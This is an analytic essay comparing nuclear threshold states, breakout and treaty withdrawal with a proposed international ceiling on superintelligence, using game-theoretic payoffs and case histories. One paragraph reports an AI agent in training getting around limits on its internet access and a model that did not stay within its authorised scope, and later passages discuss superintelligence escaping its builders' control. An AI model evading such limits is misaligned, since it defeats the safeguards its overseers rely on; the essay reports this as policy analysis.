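Whether Waltz or Schell is the better guide depends mainly on how much the first state to rearm would gain. With nuclear weapons, it might have a few bombs for a few weeks before others rebuilt theirs. Many advocates of a ceiling fear that the first state with superintelligence could gain a permanent lead. If they are right, Waltz's objection applies more strongly to AI than to bombs. If the lead would be brief and limited, Schell's arrangement is a better guide, and a ceiling could tolerate many threshold states.

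A government at the ceiling would still get some of the benefits of latency. It could threaten to build superintelligence if attacked, and it might need only months to do so, which would give an attacker less time to prevent it than Japan's rivals would have. But this threat, like the threat to restart a race after a breakout, would be hard to believe from a leader who thought superintelligence might kill everyone. It would be much more convincing from a leader who thought the danger was small. A ceiling might therefore give the most leverage to the governments least worried about the danger it is meant to prevent.

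Of the motives for stopping short of the bomb, insurance applies most directly to a ceiling on AI. Each participant would agree to stay below the ceiling as long as the others did, and would want to be ready if they stopped. In Narang's terms, they would all be insurance hedgers. Their restraint would depend on how much they trusted the monitoring, just as Japan's depends on how much it trusts the American guarantee. A few unexplained anomalies in a rival's chip records might be enough to make several participants start programmes at once.

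A country could also use its capability to bargain for a larger share of what Plan A offers to those who join. Volpe's argument suggests that it would have the most leverage before it reached the ceiling, when it had enough chips and engineers to be worth buying off but could still credibly promise to stop. If so, the founders of an agreement would do better to offer terms to followers early. A country already at the ceiling would be much harder to satisfy, because no payment would remove what it had learned.

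An AI at the ceiling can be used every day to earn money, do research and strengthen the armed forces, while a stock of plutonium is no use to its owner until someone builds a bomb. Governments and companies would therefore want to be at the ceiling even if they never meant to cross it. Nuclear hedging also took long and expensive work. By one count, only 7 of the 18 countries that pursued centrifuges mastered them, and those 7 took an average of 15 years to build a large plant. Other governments learned something about the hedgers' intentions from that effort. They would learn much less from followers that reached an AI ceiling by copying published methods.

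Companies have no territory to defend, and their own government could close them down, so the arguments about deterring attack hardly apply to them. A company that stayed ready to go past the ceiling would instead have a head start if the ceiling rose, and investors would probably value the company more highly for that. It could also press its government for lighter rules by threatening to move abroad. A company could pursue all of these ordinary business advantages without any plan to break the limit.

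### Telling a hedge from a business

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why inspectors would struggle with AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation collection. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and needs plants that outsiders can observe. Civil and military uses of AI are closely integrated and often work identically, so inspectors would need access to a country's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce visible differences, such as distinct hardware or watermarks for military systems. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to rich markets.

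Their proposal separates military AI from civil AI, but the same approach could separate preparation for a breakout from ordinary business. Japan's plutonium suggests testing whether the owner holds more than its declared purpose requires. In 2018 Japan's Atomic Energy Commission said the stock should not exceed its level at the time, about 47 tonnes, and that Rokkasho should separate only as much plutonium as reactors could use. Outsiders could check the stock against that figure without having to judge anyone's motives.

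An AI company needs only a model's finished weights to answer customers' questions. To resume a training run where it stopped, it also needs the saved state of the run, which records how the training process was adjusting each weight, together with the training data and a cluster of chips wired to work together. Inspectors could ask why a company was keeping the saved state of a model just below the ceiling, a large training cluster with no licensed run to use it, or a team that specialised in very large training runs.

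Each of these questions has innocent answers. Researchers studying a model's safety may want the saved state from several points in its training, and companies keep spare chips because demand rises and falls. Deleting the saved state wouldn't help much either, since a developer can resume training from the weights alone with some loss of efficiency. Leaders' statements would help even less than they do in the nuclear case, because several AI companies openly aim for superintelligence. Diplomacy might reveal more. A company that lobbied for a broad research exemption, or repeatedly delayed inspections, would deserve more attention than one that handed over its records.

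OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company can hold back and still keep much of what it has built. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused other training and tool use by its most capable models and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company reportedly kept the base model, the product of the first and broadest stage of training, for further work.

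OpenAI could resume training after these pauses. It announced no plans to destroy weights, give up chips or break up its training teams, and keeping the base model would let it skip one of the most expensive stages when it tried again. By the technical test alone, this looks like hedging. But there was no ceiling to hedge against, OpenAI's stated reasons concerned safety, and any company that hoped to repair a faulty model would keep the base. The episode is evidence that a firm can stop for weeks with its capability almost intact, but it is not reliable evidence of what the firm intends.

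A ceiling agreement could avoid some of this guesswork by specifying what a pause requires, such as which base models a company may keep, where it must store the saved state of unfinished runs, and whether a second party must approve their release. A company that kept a private copy would then be breaking a rule, whatever its reasons.

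## When threshold states cross, turn back or are attacked

Japan has stayed below the threshold for decades. Other states with some of the same technology tried to cross it, and a few later changed course or were attacked. Their cases are the best available evidence of how a member of an AI agreement might defect, how much warning the others would get, and what might hold it back.

### Five states that tried

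| State | What set off the attempt | What outsiders knew | Pace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Isolation, and fear of Soviet influence in southern Africa | Satellites photographed a test site in 1977 | About five years from approval to a first device in 1979 | Built six bombs, then dismantled them |
| South Korea | American troop withdrawals in 1971 | American officials found out by 1975 | Never obtained a plant to extract plutonium | Gave up the plant in 1976 |
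| Taiwan | China's first nuclear test in 1964 | Inspectors' findings and a CIA informant's reports | Perhaps a year or two from a bomb in 1988 | Closed its reactor |
| Iraq | Its own invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 | Nothing about the crash programme until 1995 | Planned to take eight months | War ended it after five |
| North Korea | Collapse of a deal with the United States in late 2002 | Most of it, as it happened | 45 months from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a test | Became a nuclear power |

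Iraq's attempt comes closest to the sudden defection that designers of a ceiling fear. Soon after the invasion of Kuwait, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel ordered engineers to make one bomb as fast as they could. They planned to use highly enriched uranium from research reactor fuel, which France and the Soviet Union had supplied and IAEA inspectors checked twice a year. When the inspectors came in November 1990, they found the fuel intact because the engineers had not yet cut into it. American bombing stopped the work in January 1991, and the inspectors learned of the plan only after Kamel defected in 1995. The weapon design was unfinished, so Iraq would probably have missed its target of April 1991. Still, a war over something else had led Iraq to start building a bomb with material it held legally.

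Until then Iraq had relied on its secret enrichment programme. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, expect a state to switch between hedging, hiding and sprinting openly for a bomb as its chance of being caught changes. A state that had only hedged under an AI agreement might therefore start a secret project if it noticed that monitoring had weakened.

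North Korea gave far more warning, but the warning made little difference. A 1994 deal with the United States had frozen its plutonium production and put about 8,000 used fuel rods in sealed storage. When the deal collapsed, North Korea broke the seals, expelled the inspectors and, in January 2003, left the treaty. It then extracted enough plutonium from the rods for several bombs. The United States never attacked, partly because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul and partly because Washington was preparing to invade Iraq. Negotiations began in August 2003, but North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. Other governments had more than three years to respond, but found no response whose consequences they were willing to accept.

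American pressure worked on South Korea and Taiwan because both depended on the United States for their defence. President Park Chung-hee began South Korea's programme after Washington withdrew about 20,000 troops, and his government ordered a reprocessing plant from France. The United States threatened the wider alliance and the loans for a nuclear power station, and Seoul cancelled the order. Taiwan gave up its reprocessing work in 1977 but later resumed it in secret. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at its nuclear research institute who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States, and within months Washington made Taiwan shut down the institute's reactor.

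A similar threat might restrain a follower that relies on American chips or a company that relies on its government's licence. It would not restrain the United States or China, neither of which has a protector. Such leverage can also backfire. South Korea's Park wanted a bomb because he had begun to doubt American protection.

South Africa built nuclear bombs and later gave them up. When a Soviet satellite spotted its test site in the Kalahari, American and Soviet pressure stopped the test but not the programme. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme after he took office in 1989. By then Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending and his government was preparing to negotiate an end to white rule. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk revealed the bombs in 1993.

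After South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons, inspectors compared the enrichment plant's production records with the remaining uranium and found no sign that any was missing. A developer that deleted a superhuman model could not offer equivalent proof, because making a secret copy leaves nothing missing. South Africa kept the uranium from its bombs, so disarming made it a threshold state again.

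### Bombing a programme

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000 (*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, 2010). An attack was more likely if the two states had fought before, if the target was highly autocratic and if their foreign policies diverged widely. All three factors describe how the attacker sees the target, so two members under a ceiling might face very different risks of attack even if they had the same chips and models.

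Strikes have had mixed results. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria did not rebuild it. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger secret programme to enrich uranium. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the strike had turned a hesitant effort into a determined one. Iraq's programme ended only after the 1991 war, when inspectors gained the right to destroy its equipment.

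The attacks on Iran have lasted much longer and have left its programme far harder to monitor. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. These dates come from an IAEA report of 13 November 2026, published in Persian in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت درباره برنامه* (2026).

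The strikes destroyed one of the three enrichment plants then operating and at least badly damaged the other two, according to Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Iran took no steps to carry it out and formally ended it in November, after the IAEA's board passed another critical resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

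A second war began on 28 February 2026. The heavy fighting died down in April, but negotiations over the nuclear programme never got going, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily. By November 2026, they had seen only the Bushehr power station for months. The IAEA could not locate 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, most of it close to weapons grade, or 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. It also did not know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, or whether the plant held any uranium. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing of Iran began, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted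 nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in June 2026 that most people thought the highly enriched uranium was still near Isfahan. The IAEA has not found that Iran diverted any of it, but cannot rule this out.

The missing uranium matters because 250 IR-6 centrifuges could do the remaining 126 SWU for a first bomb in a month. That is only a cascade and a half, which would fit in a building much smaller than Fordow. The strikes probably lengthened Iran's breakout time, which American intelligence had put at less than a week. But outsiders cannot calculate it now, because they do not know how many centrifuges still work or whether Iran can get at the uranium.

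Iran argues that it cannot admit inspectors while the United States threatens to bomb the places they would inspect. A February 2026 letter from Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, reported in September that Iran considered the IAEA's demands irrational. Iran has an obvious interest in making this argument, and it had been restricting inspectors since 2021. But attacks followed the IAEA's findings twice within 18 months, which gives any government a reason to fear that an inspection report will help its enemies choose targets or justify a war.

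Plan A would combine monitoring with the threat of destruction, so it faces the same difficulty. A member that expected an anomaly in its records to lead to air strikes would have reason to obstruct the auditors. Plan A's designers could separate monitoring from attack by requiring time for an explanation first, but that would use up some of the response window.

States might also attack a rival's AI programme before it reached the threshold. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from an assumption made by advocates of an American race to superintelligence, that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. If that advantage included the ability to disarm other countries' nuclear forces, a nuclear-armed rival might prefer a limited attack on data centres and chip factories to waiting. A project of that size would be hard to keep secret. If rivals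 could spy on it well enough to keep up, they would have less reason to attack, but the state building it would lose its lead.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, because it would require protection from almost any retaliation. But they think a rival's belief that it is possible could be enough to start a war. A promise not to abuse superintelligence would be hard to believe, because the leading state's incentives might change with its power and a later government might want different things. A ceiling that everyone trusted would reduce the fear of a rival gaining such an advantage by keeping any one state from reaching superintelligence first, but if that trust failed, the states nearest the threshold would be the obvious targets.

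### A race to rearm

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who helped found the modern study of deterrence, shared Waltz's fear of a rush to rearm and thought a world without nuclear weapons might be more dangerous than one with them. In a 2009 essay, *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?*, he imagined a dozen or so countries that had disarmed but kept plans to rebuild their weapons quickly. He wrote that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," because each country would fear that another had already started rebuilding. Whoever finished first could threaten the rest or destroy their facilities, so even a government that wanted no bombs would be afraid to wait.

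Schell thought the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons would keep the peace because "factory would deter factory". In the 1990s the American analyst Michael Mazarr proposed a less drastic version, which he called virtual nuclear arsenals. The nuclear powers would take their weapons apart and store the components separately under monitoring, so that each could reassemble them in days or weeks. Nobody could launch a surprise attack within minutes, but any aggressor would know that its victim could soon have working weapons. This would avoid some of the uncertainty in Schell's scheme, because the parts would already exist and engineers would know they worked.

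Schelling argued in a 1962 article on total disarmament that disarmed states would be safer if a head start in rearming brought little advantage. States could arrange this by spreading out their facilities and keeping spares, so that one attack could not destroy them all.

India and Pakistan provide a partial test. From the late 1980s until 1998, each could probably have assembled bombs quickly, but neither tested or openly deployed any. They got through a serious crisis over Kashmir in 1990 without an open race. India tested bombs on 11 May 1998, and Pakistan followed 17 days later. This supports Schell in one respect, since Pakistan responded too quickly for India to exploit its lead. It also supports Schelling, because one state's decision led both to cross the threshold almost at once. The test is only partial because both countries probably had usable weapons before 1998 and so were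 not disarmed in Schell's sense.

Under a ceiling on AI, a follower could probably respond less effectively than Pakistan did. If a government broke out and its rivals needed a month to notice and another to restart, they would be two months behind. At the pace that Gan's main example reaches just before TED-AI, two months of progress would cover about 70% of the distance from the Automated Coder to TED-AI. That lead might give the government far more capable systems, though nobody knows whether these could stop rivals from catching up.

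Having many participants strengthens both arguments. With twelve developers at the ceiling, a defector would have to stop eleven rivals, several of them with data centres it could not easily reach, which supports Schell's argument. But there would also be more possible defectors and more false alarms. If each of the twelve had one unexplained anomaly in its chip records every two years, the participants would have to interpret six a year, any of which might come during a crisis over trade or Taiwan.

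Unlike Schelling's world, a world with a ceiling on AI would also still have nuclear weapons. A state with missile submarines could threaten retaliation even after a rival had built a stronger AI, so it would have less reason to panic. This reassurance would fail if superintelligence could find the submarines or disable the missiles, and the many participants without nuclear weapons would not have it. Schelling's race is therefore more likely if leaders believe superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence, whether or not they are right.

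### Would a defector want to win?

Unlike a nuclear weapon, superintelligence might escape the control of the government that builds it. Katzke and Futerman argue that this changes the incentive to defect, because the assumptions that make defection attractive also make it more dangerous. An AI able to defeat every army could also defeat the state that made it. A lead would be decisive only if progress were too fast for rivals to keep up, and that speed would leave little time to develop methods of control.

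Katzke and Futerman model the choice between racing and holding back as a game in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, because it gets 10 instead of 2. They call this a trust dilemma, unlike the prisoner's dilemma in Gan's game. With their numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even very imperfect monitoring could give it enough confidence to do so.

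That conclusion depends on how little the lone defector gets. If it got 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would cooperate, and if it got more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Gan gives a cheater that nobody stops a payoff of 3.2, against 2.5 for a mutual pause, assuming that the cheater runs a 20% risk of catastrophe. If that risk rose above 34%, with everything else the same, cheating would have a lower payoff than the pause even if nobody found out. So two leaders with the same chips could reasonably make opposite choices if one thought the risk was 20% and the other thought it was 40%.

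A government that distrusts its rivals may still build superintelligence even if it fears losing control of it. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it waits, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence first, which it considers just as bad. It therefore builds, although it would prefer that nobody did. To change its decision, monitoring would have to lower the chance of China building first to below 10%.

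This becomes much harder with more developers, because any one of them could defect. The table shows how likely each of the others must be to hold back before a state would hold back too. It assumes that the others decide independently and that one defection does as much harm as several.

| Other developers at the ceiling | Katzke and Futerman's payoffs | Lone defector gets 9 instead of 2 | The 10% example |
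|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | 48% | 79% | 97% |
| 5 | 64% | 87% | 98% |
| 11 | 82% | 94% | 99% |
| 29 | 93% | 98% | 99.6% |

Under Katzke and Futerman's own payoffs, the case for cooperation is strong when a state has one rival. With eleven rivals, the state would need 82% confidence that each will cooperate, and in the 10% example it would need to be almost certain that they all will. The problem is smaller than the table suggests if some developers are too weak to get far before others stop them, and larger if the least worried developer is much more willing to take risks than the rest.

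Safety research during a pause could also raise the temptation to cheat. If it cut the cheater's risk in Gan's game from 20% to 5% and the risk of continuing the pause from 10% to 2%, a successful cheater would gain 1.2 more than by cooperating, up from 0.7. The same research would make it safer for everyone to raise the ceiling together, so the dangerous period is when one government believes the problem is solved but the others do not yet agree.

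Katzke and Futerman also warn that whoever controlled superintelligence could overwhelm the institutions of their own country. This is another reason for a democracy to hold back, but a leader who expected to be in control might see it as a reason to go ahead.

### Leaving by the front door

A member that wanted to cross might not need to cheat, since most arms agreements let members leave. Finke surveyed eight treaties or groups of treaties and found that they mainly set out how one member could withdraw, usually by giving notice. None listed conditions that would end the whole agreement.

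| Agreement | Notice required | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years | Japan, in 1934 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | North Korea, in 1993 and 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | United States, in 2001 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | One year | United States, twice |
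| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Twelve months | Nobody |

For an AI agreement, Finke recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. He acknowledges that, with a fixed end date, developers that expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last months getting ready to race.

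He proposes letting members withdraw only in extraordinary circumstances and with four months' notice, which is shorter than most, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that other researchers had studied. The right to withdraw is mainly meant to let members stay ahead of a newcomer. If no outsider could catch up, he would leave that right out, partly because of the disputes over withdrawals from the nuclear and missile-defence treaties.

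If a member at a ceiling three quarters of the way up Gan's scale gave four months' notice, obeyed the rules until the notice expired and then broke out, it would reach TED-AI about six and a half months after giving notice. Its rivals could give notice within days and start only days behind it. Leaving lawfully would therefore give a member much less advantage than a secret breakout, which makes leaving lawfully the safer route for a dissatisfied member to have. But one member's notice could end the agreement for everybody within four months.

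States leaving a treaty have also used the notice period to prepare for what the treaty banned. Japanese naval designers were already working on battleships far larger than the Washington Naval Treaty allowed when Japan gave notice in December 1934. American engineers broke ground on missile-defence silos in Alaska within days of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's end in June 2002. An AI agreement would need to specify whether a departing member could assemble training clusters, or copy weights out of monitored sites, during its notice period.

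North Korea found another weakness, in the Non-Proliferation Treaty's three-month notice period for withdrawal. It gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal one day before the three months ended. The notice had given diplomats time to negotiate, which is the best argument for requiring it. But when North Korea withdrew again in January 2003, it claimed that only the one remaining day was left to run. Many governments still do not recognise the withdrawal, but that did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. An AI agreement could prevent this shortcut by making a member that suspends its withdrawal start the full notice period again if it later decides to leave.

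Iran may be the next to try. Its parliament has at least ten proposals to leave the treaty (UA.News, *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*). Ebrahim Rezaei, a spokesman for the parliament's national security committee, wants to raise enrichment to 90% and says keeping the capability would give Iran options if its leaders changed their nuclear policy (Lebanon 24, *إيران تدرس الانسحاب من معاهدة حظر الانتشار النووي*). In late November 2026 the committee's chairman said parliament could pass a withdrawal law quickly once the leadership decided. The foreign ministry said it had made no such decision (Vestnik Kavkaza, *Иран готов выйти из ДНЯО, заявили в парламенте*). Grossi said leaving would not be wise (ABC Color, *El OIEA pide a Irán cooperación para poder verificar si su programa*, 2026).

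Iran could cite two bombing campaigns meant to keep it from a bomb as the extraordinary events that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires for withdrawal. That gives it a stronger legal case for leaving than North Korea had. Under the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, a member's withdrawal does not take effect while it is in an armed conflict. An AI agreement could copy that rule to discourage members from leaving during a crisis. But a government that thought it was fighting for survival would probably ignore the rule, and a government under attack might refuse to join an agreement it could not leave.
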